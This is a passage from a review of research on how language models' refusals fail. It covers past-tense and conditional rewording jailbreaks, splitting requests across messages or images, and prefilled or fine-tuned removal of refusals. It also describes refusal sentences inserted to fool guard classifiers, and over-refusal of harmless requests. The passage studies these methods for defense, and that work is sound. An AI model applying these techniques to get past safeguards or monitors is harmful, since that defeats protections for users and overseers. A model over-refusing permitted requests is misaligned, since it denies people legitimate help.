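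The future-tense results give some support to this reading. Rewording requests in the future tense worked less well than rewording them in the past tense on every model tested, whereas one might expect both to work equally well if unfamiliar grammar were the whole problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models may treat a plan as more dangerous than a piece of history. They could not inspect the training data to find out.

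OpenAI's o1 models provide more direct evidence because they reason before answering and show the user a summary of that reasoning. In successful attacks, the summary typically included an acknowledgment that the request might be harmful, but the model often answered anyway because the question was about the past. The answers were often less useful to an attacker, for instance explaining in general how people write a certain kind of article without writing one, so the 78% for o1-preview probably overstates the danger. GPT-4o produced no summary of its reasoning and may have failed for a different reason.

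Tense still affects whether newer models refuse. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 60 harmful requests, in English and Hausa and with four ways of placing the request in time. The models gave unsafe responses to 60.0% of present-tense requests, 84.4% of past-tense ones and 42.8% of future-tense ones. The high present-tense rate is a weakness of the test, because some requests concerned exam cheating or tampering with electricity meters, which developers may never have trained the models to refuse, and an automated judge applied a strict standard. Even so, these models gave fewer unsafe responses in the future tense than in the present, whereas almost every model in the 2024 experiment gave more.

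The two studies' results may differ because they started from different kinds of sentence. The requests in JailbreakBench are commands, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion's rewrites turned them into questions as well as changing their tense. Said and Sani's present-tense examples were already how-to questions. If models refuse commands more readily than questions, the question form would have helped Andriushchenko and Flammarion's rewrites in either tense, while Said and Sani's could benefit only from the change in tense.

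### Commands, questions and conditionals

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, separated tense from other features of grammar. They rewrote the same 100 requests in seven ways, including as statements, conditional sentences and questions in the present, past and future tense. They tried each version ten times on 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The conditional was the most effective form on every model, raising the attack success rate by 15 to 71 percentage points over commands.

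Their results for one small model, Gemma 2 2B, help to explain the past-tense attack. With one response per request, the model refused all 100 requests when they were phrased as commands. It answered 11 when they were phrased as present-tense questions, 12 as future-tense questions, 17 as past-tense questions and 24 as conditionals. For this model, most of the past-tense attack's effect therefore came from turning a command into a question, and the past tense added six more answers.

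Klerings and colleagues also analyzed the published instruction-tuning data for Olmo 3, Apertus and Tulu 3 and found far more commands than questions. This avoids the circularity in earlier work, where researchers had to infer gaps in the training data from successful attacks. Training on a more varied mix of sentence forms cut the worst-case attack success rate from 85% to 8% without reducing the model's general abilities. However, the imbalance may not explain the size of the effect in each model. Apertus 8B had the largest increase of the 16 models and Tulu 3 70B the smallest, although commands dominated the training data for both.

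To test whether grammar was causing the refusals, the researchers amplified a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to commands. They found it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features people can often interpret. With the feature amplified, the model refused every harmful request that it had previously answered when phrased in another grammatical form. Amplifying randomly chosen features by the same amount caused refusals in about 18% of cases.

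Refusal still depended heavily on harm. When the researchers suppressed the command feature on harmful commands, the model gave a harmful answer to only 8% of them. Amplifying the feature made the model refuse 49% to 66% of the borderline but harmless requests it had previously answered, but a separate test showed no sign that commands alone lead to refusal of everyday requests. Klerings and colleagues compare the mechanism to a soft AND gate, in which refusal depends on harmful content and command form together. A simple probe for harm worked about equally well on every sentence form, though its accuracy was only around 70%. This suggests that the model's internal representation of harm changes less with grammar than its refusals do.

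### The same request across turns, images and languages

*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general standard that if a model responds safely to one input, it should respond safely to another that has the same meaning and differs only in structure, such as its language or whether it arrives in one message or several. The standard excludes attacks that add new instructions or a persuasive story, because those change the meaning. It also leaves out some cases of mismatched generalization, such as a request for material from an obscure website that refusal training never mentioned.

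Researchers built matched sets of harmful requests and gave them to models from 2023 and 2024. For text, they compared requests sent in one message with the same requests spread over several, and found similar average success rates of 21.0% and 24.1%. But the successful requests differed between formats. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several messages and 8.3% only in one. A developer who compared only the averages would have missed many of the failures.

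Putting the text in images had larger effects. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 3% of the requests as plain text and 72% when the same words appeared in a single image. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 1% as text and none in a single image, but 25% when the researchers divided the words among several images. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the judge scored the response above zero in any run, which raises these rates.

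Some low success rates in this experiment came from poor comprehension. When requests appeared in images, those in Welsh or Tamil succeeded less often than those in English (8.58% against 22.35%). The models properly understood 2.83% of the Welsh and Tamil images, compared with 44.82% of requests written as text in those languages.

Broomfield and colleagues then built a defense that relies on the model's own understanding. Before answering, the model rewrites the input as a plain English instruction that states its core intent. If the model refuses the rewritten version, the system returns that refusal. Otherwise, the model answers the original input. With GPT-4o doing both the rewriting and the answering, the success rate of two strong image attacks fell from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless inputs rose only from 13% to 17%. With NeMo Guardrails, a widely used filtering system, the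 attacks succeeded at a similar rate of 7%, but the system refused 42% of harmless inputs.

The drop from 44% to 6% is good evidence of a generalization failure in GPT-4o. The model could recover the meaning of most of these inputs and would refuse the plain version, but it did not extend that refusal to the unusual format. This would be a capability failure only if abilities that need prompting are discounted.

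*Playing Language Game with LLMs Leads to Jailbreaking* (Peng et al., 2024) similarly concludes that what models learn from safety training does not carry over between linguistic formats. Its evidence comes from language games, which alter words by a fixed rule, as Pig Latin does. These games are closer to the ciphers in earlier work than to a change of tense, because the model has to work out the rule before it can read the request.

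### When harmless requests look harmful

If refusal depends partly on surface features, models should also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) reports that XSTest, a benchmark for this over-refusal, attributes it to lexical overfitting, or sensitivity to certain words instead of their meaning. Broomfield and colleagues found the same problem with formats when they put harmless requests into the image formats used by their attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69.44% of these requests.

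Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace over-refusal to how developers build refusal data. A harmful request usually contains much that is harmless. For example, someone who asks for help making a video with fake customer testimonials is also asking for help, making a video and promoting a product. Training pairs the whole request with a refusal without marking which part was harmful, so the harmless parts can become refusal triggers too.

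To test this, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. They then made three further versions. The first reworded the request but kept all its content, the second could drop one element, and the third could drop any number. They measured how often two models refused these harmless requests before and after refusal training that also included ordinary helpful answers.

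| Version of the harmless request | Llama 3 (uncensored), before | After | Llama 2, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Reworded, same content | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| One element may be missing | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
| Any elements may be missing | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

Refusal training clearly caused the models to refuse harmless requests similar to the training examples, and the refusal rate fell as the requests became less similar. Rewording the requests without changing their content lowered the rate after training by less than one percentage point in both models. The rate fell substantially only when GPT-4o could drop people, objects or actions, which also changed the meaning. In this experiment, the models therefore seem to have responded to harmless topics and actions more than to particular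 words. That is still a mistake about what makes a request harmful, but it is not the kind of sensitivity to wording described in the past-tense study.

The repair supports this interpretation. Xue and colleagues added 248 harmless requests derived from the triggers, with helpful answers, to the training data and compared the result with using about 22,000 general examples instead. The Llama 3 model refused 95.75% of a set of grade-school math problems after training with the general examples, but only 0.99% with the targeted ones. The attack success rate on a benchmark of harmful requests fell from 85.71% before any of this training to 1.36% with the general examples and 7.95% with the targeted ones. All these scores come from a program that searched for refusal phrases, so they don't measure how useful the answers were. Still, the model learned to distinguish harmful from harmless requests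 far better from a few harmless examples that resembled the harmful ones than from many unrelated examples.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examines the responses in training data, rather than the requests, as a possible cause of false refusals. It divides each refusal into a stock statement, such as an apology, and an explanation of what is wrong with the request, so that researchers can train a model on either part alone.

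### Stock refusals and shallow alignment

Those stock statements are central to what Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment. Their comparison of trained and base models showed that refusal training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. On 330 harmful requests, Llama 2's chat model began 96.1% of its responses with one of two stock phrases, and Gemma's began 96.7% with a single phrase. A model can score perfectly on plain requests by learning little more than when to produce such a phrase, because the rest of a refusal follows naturally from its opening.

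Their explanation is that the probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training reduces the first factor to zero, the product is zero, even if the model would certainly continue once it had started. In that case, an attacker who gets the model past the first token will get the rest of the answer.

Qi and colleagues tried to extend the effect by training Llama 2 on 256 unnatural examples, in which a response gives up to 100 tokens of harmful help and then refuses. Before this training, when given the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued it in 42% to 57% of cases. Afterward, it did so in less than 5%. The success rate of attack strings optimized by an algorithm also fell, from 36.5% to 18.4% on one benchmark and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. The model became only slightly less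 helpful on ordinary tasks.

Shallow refusals are also easy to remove. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and the model's predictions changed most at the start of its responses. Full fine-tuning on the same kind of data led to 88.9% harmful responses, but penalizing changes to the first five tokens reduced this to 4.6%. To strengthen the rest of the response, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples, which nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100, averaged over three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal signs of harm become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, so a model may be able to recognize harm at a point where it has not learned to stop.

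Klerings and colleagues found that the deeper alignment developed by Qi and colleagues did not fix the sensitivity to sentence form. A model can therefore learn to recover from a bad opening without learning to refuse a harmful request phrased as a conditional. This is some evidence against explaining the past-tense attack in the same way, by saying that a question about history invites an informative opening instead of a stock refusal.

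### How refusal phrases mislead guard models

Guard models, the separate classifiers that developers use to check prompts and responses for harm, can learn a similar shortcut. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines two datasets used to train them. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled "harmful". A guard trained on such data can classify nearly all refusals correctly by looking for refusal language, without checking whether the rest of the response is harmful.

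Feng and colleagues tested nine guards by inserting a refusal sentence into otherwise unchanged harmful responses. They counted how often at least one of three such sentences changed a guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. For comparison, they inserted three non-refusal sentences, including an irrelevant fact.

| Guard model | Training data | Verdict changed by a refusal sentence | Verdict changed by a control sentence |
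|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis2 | 4.93% | 3.55% |

WildGuard had correctly flagged 67.38% of the harmful responses, so adding a refusal sentence to the start of them could reverse more than half of those correct verdicts. Refusals themselves hardly affected the two guards trained on Aegis2 data. That dataset includes 5,200 extra safe responses, many of which explain a danger or offer other help instead of only refusing, so refusal is less closely tied to safety in the data. The comparison supports Feng and colleagues' explanation but does not prove it, because the guards also differ in other ways and the researchers did not retrain one guard on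 both kinds of data.

The shortcut is partly separate from the ability to recognize a genuine refusal. In seven guards, switching off a small set of internal components associated with the shortcut reduced the average share of changed verdicts from 16.39% to 3.44%, while the guards remained almost as good at identifying harmful responses and genuine refusals.

These results concern classifiers that judge responses, not models that decide whether to answer a request, but they affect some measurements of jailbreaks. Klerings and colleagues used WildGuard as their judge, and in nine of its ten disagreements with a human, it labelled a response a refusal when the human considered it compliance. Their attack success rates may therefore be somewhat too low, especially if models often apologized before giving harmful help.

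### The limits of a surface-feature explanation

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes behavioral safety, where a model refuses particular wordings, from structural safety, where it avoids harm however the request is worded. It argues that a model that refuses a specific sentence pattern has learned a surface association, not the concept of harm. The experiment with Gemma 2 suggests, though, that a model can learn both a surface association and something about harm. Gemma 2's refusals depended on grammar, but most persisted when the researchers suppressed its signal for commands.

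Competing objectives could also explain sensitivity to wording, without any gap in refusal training, because a question probably invites an answer more strongly than a command to do something harmful. The fixes by Andriushchenko and Flammarion and by Klerings and colleagues do not rule this out, since training on new sentence forms could change both how strongly the model tends to refuse and how naturally it answers.

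The explanation also does not predict which surface features will matter. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal carries over between languages because models represent the same idea similarly in each, but poorly between tenses because models have to represent those differently. Yet *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and Qwen2.5 7B with 74.9%. Shared representations may help refusal carry over, but they seem to do so much less reliably for languages that are scarce in the training data.

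## Does a jailbroken model still register internally that the request is harmful?

A model's answer to a harmful request rarely shows whether the model missed the harm or registered it and answered anyway. Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for signs of recognition inside it, as Klerings and colleagues did for different sentence forms. Several later studies that applied the same idea to jailbreaks suggest that some attacks leave recognition largely intact, but the tools for reading a model's internals can easily mislead.

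### How researchers read activations

A language model represents each token of a prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer adds to their values. Activations at later tokens also carry information from earlier ones. Many researchers assume that a concept such as harm corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that a prompt's activations lie further along that direction when the concept is more strongly present.

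Researchers can test whether a model represents harmfulness by training a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate harmful from harmless prompts using only the model's activations. If the probe works on new prompts, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two groups, but that information may not be about harm itself, and the model may not use it.

Difference in means is a simpler method. Researchers average the activations for a set of harmful prompts H, do the same for a set of harmless prompts B, and subtract:

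r = (1/|H|) Σ x(t), over t in H, − (1/|B|) Σ x(t), over t in B

Here x(t) is the activation for prompt t at a chosen layer and token. In an invented example with two numbers per activation, the harmful prompts average (5, 2) and the harmless ones average (1, 2). The difference, r, is (4, 0), so only the first number matters. A new prompt at (4, 9) falls on the harmful side because its first number, 4, is above the midpoint of 3.

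Researchers can also steer a model, which means adding a direction to its activations or removing it from them, and check whether the model's behavior changes. If it does, the direction has a causal effect on behavior and is not just a detectable pattern.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied this method to 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and read the activations at the tokens that the chat format adds after the user's message. From many candidate directions in each model, they chose the one that best controlled refusal. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

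When Arditi and colleagues added this direction to Gemma 7B, the model refused to list the health benefits of yoga and called yoga potentially harmful. The model may have come to treat yoga as dangerous, or it may have been pushed into refusing and then produced a reason to match. The method cannot distinguish these explanations, because the harmful prompts used to find the direction were also the ones the models refused. For the same reason, their finding that attack strings optimized by an algorithm suppress this direction does not show whether the strings stop a model from registering harm or only stop it from refusing.

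A single direction is also an incomplete description of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of refusals and found that they differed. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of unclear requests or of tasks the model could not do. Steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, so one direction can control refusal well without fully describing it.

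### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for an internal signal of harmfulness separate from refusal. They had noticed that models refuse harmful instructions much less often without the formatting tokens that normally follow the user's message. This suggested that the decision to refuse forms partly at those tokens, after the model has processed the whole request. They therefore compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the full prompt.

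Comparing the models' mistakes with their correct responses helps identify what the activations encode at the last token of the instruction and at the end of the full prompt. Harmful requests that a model refused formed one cluster of activations, and harmless requests that it accepted formed another. At the last token of the instruction, the mistakes mostly grouped by harm, so a harmful request that the model accepted lay closer to the harmful requests it refused. At the end of the full prompt, the mistakes grouped by whether the model refused or accepted the request.

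The harmfulness direction is the difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at the instruction's last token. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction is only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. But steering a harmless request along either direction makes the model refuse, so refusals alone could not show that the two directions do different things.

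Zhao and colleagues separated the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction with a reply-inversion test. They added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Recognizing harm should therefore produce an agreeable word instead of a refusal. For a request about baking a cake, the model replied "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". For a dangerous request, where the correct reply is "Certainly", they could produce a "No" either by reversing the harmfulness direction or by adding the refusal direction.

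That last result suggests that the refusal direction promotes negative words even when they give the wrong answer about harm. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that the direction may elicit the words of a refusal without representing the idea of declining. The test is therefore better evidence for what the harmfulness direction does than for what the refusal direction represents.

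In successful jailbreaks, the researchers found that the refusal signal was low overall, but the harm signal remained strong for some types of jailbreak. They concluded that "certain jailbreak methods" reduce refusal without reversing the model's judgment of harm. Persuasion attacks are an example. Among persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, a classifier based on the model's own harm signal identified 75% as harmful, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a guard model. By this measure, about three quarters of those attacks were cases of informed compliance, and in the other quarter the harm signal was too weak for the classifier to identify the request as harmful.

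Models seem to acquire much of this harm signal before refusal training. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, studied 12 small models, including base models and models whose refusals had been removed. A direction fitted to 100 examples of each class separated harmful from harmless requests with an average AUROC of 0.982. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory study of 39 stages in the training of one 7-billion-parameter model, steered the finished assistant with directions taken from different stages. Directions from late pretraining had a modest effect, and those from later training had a much larger one.

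These findings fit the mismatched generalization hypothesis, because models seem to have a concept of harm before later training connects it to refusal. Fine-tuning can also undo this connection while barely changing the model's internal harm signal, as Zhao and colleagues found when they trained a model to accept harmful instructions.

### What persists when an attack succeeds

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, traced the effects of jailbreaks in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to individual attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They compared harmful requests with attacked versions of the same requests, keeping only pairs in which the model refused the original and answered the attacked version. About 10,000 attack samples yielded 378 such pairs for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3.

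For each head, they measured how much its output at the end of the prompt contributed to the refusal direction. They then compared the distributions of these scores for harmless requests, plain harmful requests and attacked requests, using the overlap coefficient:

OVL = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx

The overlap between two distributions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share no values. A head counted as sensitive to harm if its scores for harmless and harmful requests had an overlap below 0.5. It counted as affected by the attack if its scores for harmful requests with and without the attack also had an overlap below 0.5.

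In Llama 3, attacks lowered the scores of 21 attention heads, mostly in early layers, and raised those of 17, mostly in middle layers. Another 80 heads were sensitive to harm but changed little under attack. Llama 2 had 20, 19 and 43 heads in these groups. Yin and colleagues weakened the refusal signal from some of the suppressed heads while the models read plainly worded harmful requests that they normally refused. Doing this to eight heads raised the share of requests answered from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama 3 and 81.6% in Llama 2, compared with 4.0% and 10.2% for about 20 random heads. Changing a few heads can therefore make a model comply with a plainly worded harmful request, but real attacks may also work in other ways.

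The signal that persists is weaker than the name "robust harmful features" suggests. In the middle layers of Llama 2, average activation strength fell 44%, from 0.397 for plain harmful requests to 0.222 under successful attack. In Llama 3 it fell 28%. The researchers measured activity along the refusal direction, not the harmfulness direction of Zhao and colleagues, so they cannot show directly that the remaining activity represents a judgment of harm.

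Another problem is that the heads whose scores rose may be reacting to the attack's odd template and not to the harm. When Yin and colleagues traced each score back to parts of the prompt, the two affected groups of heads responded in much the same way to the words of the harmful request, but the template pushed one group's scores strongly down and the other's strongly up. The harmless prompts in the comparison were ordinary instructions without such templates, so the experiment could not distinguish a reaction to the template from a reaction to harm. The heads that changed little are better evidence that some recognition of harm survives, since they respond to plain harmful requests and keep a similar response under attack.

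### Does connecting harm to refusal stop jailbreaks?

If a model registers the harm in a disguised request but fails to refuse, strengthening the connection between its internal signals for harm and refusal should stop the attack. This would not help a model that registers no harm, because it would have no harm signal to connect to refusal. The training in *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this.

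They began by measuring both signals during successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, and found a different pattern for each of three types:

| Type of attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harm signal while answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is given a persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Another model rewrites the request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| The request is disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

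Only the persona attack fits the simple explanation that the model registers harm in the request but does not refuse. In the rewriting attack, the model gave a harmful answer even though its internal representation of the prompt showed little sign of harm. The refusal signal was also present, which is hard to explain if that signal alone controls refusal.

Chua and colleagues say that the model recognizes harmful content while generating it, even when it did not recognize the request as harmful. But they found the direction they use to represent harm at the answer stage by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, and they measured it over the first 32 tokens of each response, so a strong signal might reflect little more than harmful text in the answer. Even if the signal is real recognition, it arrives after the model has begun to comply, and Qi and colleagues had already found that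 refusal training acts mainly on a response's opening.

HARC, the researchers' training method, teaches the model to activate both signals on harmful prompts and neither on harmless ones, both while it reads the prompt and while it answers. A penalty keeps the model's behavior on harmless prompts close to that of the original model. The researchers also trained a comparison model on the same prompts and refusals without connecting the signals. The table shows attack success rates, and its last row shows over-refusal on XSTest.

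| | Llama 3.1 8B, original | Refusals only | HARC | Qwen2.5 7B, original | Refusals only | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 15.7% | 14.0% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 27.5% | 4.0% |
| Nested fiction | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Code disguise | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 50.5% | 34.0% |
| Over-refusal | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |

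Much of the protection came from the extra refusal examples, which alone stopped most rewriting and persuasion attacks on Llama. They also more than doubled over-refusal, so the comparison model may have learned to refuse more readily in general. HARC stopped about as many attacks or more while reducing over-refusal. A model is unlikely to do both unless it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well. A stricter test would also include harmless requests disguised in the same ways, since XSTest contains none.

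HARC's training also strengthens the harm signal, so it is not a clean test of whether the original model already recognized the harm. The rewriting attack suppressed this signal in the original Llama's reading of the prompt, but after training the signal was strong. HARC may have connected refusal to a faint recognition that the model already had, or it may have improved the recognition. An experiment that held the harm signal fixed and changed only its effect on refusal would be more conclusive.

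*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tried something closer to this on Qwen2.5 1.5B, without retraining the model. The attack supplied the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue. A monitor that read the model's harm signal caught every attacked harmful prompt with no false alarms. The researchers then added the harm direction to the activations during the answer. The best settings restored refusal on 71% to 83% of harmful prompts, but also caused refusal on 40% to 50% of harmless ones. The model still contained the information needed to detect harmful prompts, but amplifying it in every response was too indiscriminate to produce selective refusal. HARC may have done better because training changed how the models processed different inputs, although HARC also used larger models and different attacks.

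Code disguise was the exception in the HARC results. Chua and colleagues explain that the models treated these prompts much like harmless ones, which left almost no signal for the training to strengthen. Although this looks like a capability failure, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was probably capable of detecting the harm, because it learned to refuse most of these requests when the researchers combined HARC with training on pairs of better and worse responses. The attack success rate fell to 6.0%, with over-refusal at 10.0%, slightly below the original model's.

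### What a probe may be detecting

Most of these studies depend on a direction or classifier that researchers found using plain requests and then applied to disguised ones. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows that such classifiers can fail badly on prompts from new datasets. Its probes, trained on activations from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, were more than 98% accurate on prompts from the same datasets as the training examples. On harmful prompts from other datasets, their accuracy was never above 44% and was often close to zero. One probe for Gemma 3 27B classified every prompt in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, as harmless.

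These were plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks. The probe that scored 0% was trained on a dataset called ForbiddenQuestions, paired with harmless instructions. It may have learned to separate questions from commands, which would explain why it classified the commands in HarmBench as harmless.

Even the high scores on familiar data are weak evidence that the probes detect harm, because differences in vocabulary alone could produce them. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to the model, was 84% to 100% accurate on the same kind of test, and usually above 95%.

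Wang and colleagues tested the probes by having GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of harmful requests while keeping their grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless requests, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes had apparently learned how the requests in a dataset are phrased. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. Reading activations from other layers or using other types of classifier did not solve the problem.

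Evidence that a jailbroken model still registers a request as harmful could therefore show only that a probe detected a familiar phrase or trigger word. Many jailbreaks leave the original request intact inside a longer prompt, so the probe can still detect any trigger words in it. The detector that Yin and colleagues built from their results may also be detecting only familiar wording. With Gemma 2B, it scored 0.976 out of 1 on one benchmark of attacks, but only 0.645 on ToxicChat.

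The failure is in the probes and does not show that the models don't understand harm. Three of the models classified the requests with 96.5% to 100% accuracy when Wang and colleagues asked them to. A model may represent harm in a way that a simple probe trained on one dataset does not detect. The objection therefore removes some of the evidence that models recognize harmful requests, but it does not show that they fail to recognize them.

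### Successful attacks have lower harm scores

A probe that works reasonably well may still give a misleading picture of successful attacks. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, took 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals from JailbreakBench and tested each one on its own and inside a jailbreak template. Harmful and harmless goals received the same kinds of template, so a score could not separate them just by detecting a template. The researchers scored each prompt for harm using attention patterns in Llama 3.1 8B, then let the model answer without interference.

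The templates raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 5% to 27%. They also lowered the AUROC for distinguishing harmful from harmless goals from 0.936 to 0.803, so the internal signs of harm became less clear but did not disappear.

The 27 attacks that succeeded tended to have lower harm scores than the 73 that failed. A successful attack had a higher score than a failed one in only 22% of possible pairs (an AUROC of 0.220, where about 0.5 would mean the score had no relation to success). A filter set to block about 5% of harmless prompts stopped 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones.

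Luo and colleagues warn developers who use such scores as filters that the filter mostly stops attacks the model would have refused anyway. If recognizing harm helps cause refusal, attacks should succeed more often where recognition is weak, which is what they found. Of the 27 successful attacks, 23 scored as no more harmful than many harmless prompts. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that jailbroken models generally register the harm in full and answer anyway.

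The link between low scores and successful jailbreaks does not establish a capability failure. The score used attention patterns and was trained on another dataset, so it may have missed harm that the model represented elsewhere. Some requests may also have been milder than others, which would lower their scores and make the model more likely to answer them. The few harmful requests that Llama answered without any template also tended to have low scores (AUROC 0.128). But the link remained after the researchers adjusted for template type and each request's score without a template, so mildness is unlikely to explain all of it.

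The pattern is fairly consistent but not universal. Qwen showed a similar reversal with its own scores, though only ten of the attacks on it succeeded. On Mistral, scores had little relationship to attack success, probably because the model already answered 68% of the plain harmful requests. Seven stronger attack methods were also tested on Llama, each with two judges. Successful attacks scored clearly lower than failed ones in six of these 14 combinations and clearly higher in none. In the original experiment, a second judge counted 14 successes instead of 27, but the AUROC was still 0.220.

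The model's attention features did contain information about which attacks would work. When Luo and colleagues used the same features to train a classifier on attack outcomes instead of harm, it reached an AUROC of 0.930, and 0.875 on types of template it had not seen in training. Registering harm and being about to comply therefore seem to be partly separate states of the model, as Zhao and colleagues also found.

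When the researchers encoded only the harmful prompts, using Base64 or simple ciphers, the harm score appeared to distinguish them well from harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. But a statistic that measured only how varied the characters were did even better. When they encoded the harmless prompts too, the harm score's AUROC fell to chance, at 0.50 to 0.52. The models may have been unable to read the encoded text, or the score may not have worked on it. In either case, when a study encodes only its harmful prompts, a high AUROC can reflect the encoding rather than any recognition of harm.

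The same experiments suggest that Wang and colleagues' near-zero accuracies may exaggerate how much information the probes lost. A probe classifies a prompt as harmful if its score is above a fixed threshold. If all the scores in a new dataset are lower, the probe can classify every prompt as harmless even though harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones. Luo and colleagues found that thresholds often failed before rankings did. On one set of jailbreaks, their score still ranked prompts fairly well (AUROC 0.850), but F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.925 to 0.559 at the original threshold. A shift in scores would not explain why Wang and colleagues' probes reacted to the phrasing of harmless requests.

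### Which evidence survives the objection?

High accuracy on familiar data is no longer strong evidence that a model represents harm as such. Llorente-Saguer's figure of 0.982 for small models is therefore weaker evidence of this, at least until researchers test the direction on harmless requests with the same phrasing and vocabulary. A detector flagging a jailbreak prompt is also weaker evidence that the model registered the harm in it.

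Causal experiments provide better evidence than probe readings. In the reply-inversion test, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer to a question about harm, which would not happen if the model made no use of that direction. The direction could still partly represent alarming vocabulary, since a model might use vocabulary to judge harm. The experiment also used ordinary requests. Zhao and colleagues based their claim that the harm judgment survives a jailbreak on readings of the direction in jailbreak prompts, and the probe failures cast doubt on such readings. A stronger test would steer the model during a jailbreak to see whether the remaining harm signal still affects its judgment.

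*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides causal evidence that does not depend on a probe. The researchers disabled between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's parameters, chosen because they helped it produce harmful answers. Under several kinds of jailbreak, the models produced far less harmful content but could still detect harmful requests, explain why they were harmful and refuse them. The researchers measured these abilities from the models' responses, so trigger words in the activations could not have produced the result.

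The altered models sometimes refused even to classify or explain a request, and the researchers had to get past those refusals to show that the models could still do both. The experiment shows that producing harmful content and recognizing it rely on partly separate mechanisms, so a model can have one ability without the other. It doesn't show whether a model uses its ability to recognize harm during a given jailbreak.

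Matched comparisons are also still useful evidence, though they support narrower conclusions than the studies sometimes draw. Yin and colleagues compared each request with an attacked version of itself, so the attack, not a difference in subject, must have caused the drop in the refusal signal. The signal that remained is less informative, because any trigger words in the request may have remained too. Luo and colleagues put harmful and harmless goals on similar topics into the same kinds of template, so their AUROC of 0.803 is some of the better evidence that part of the harm signal persists under attack. Their comparison of successful and failed attacks is equally good evidence that the signal tends to be weakest when the attack works.

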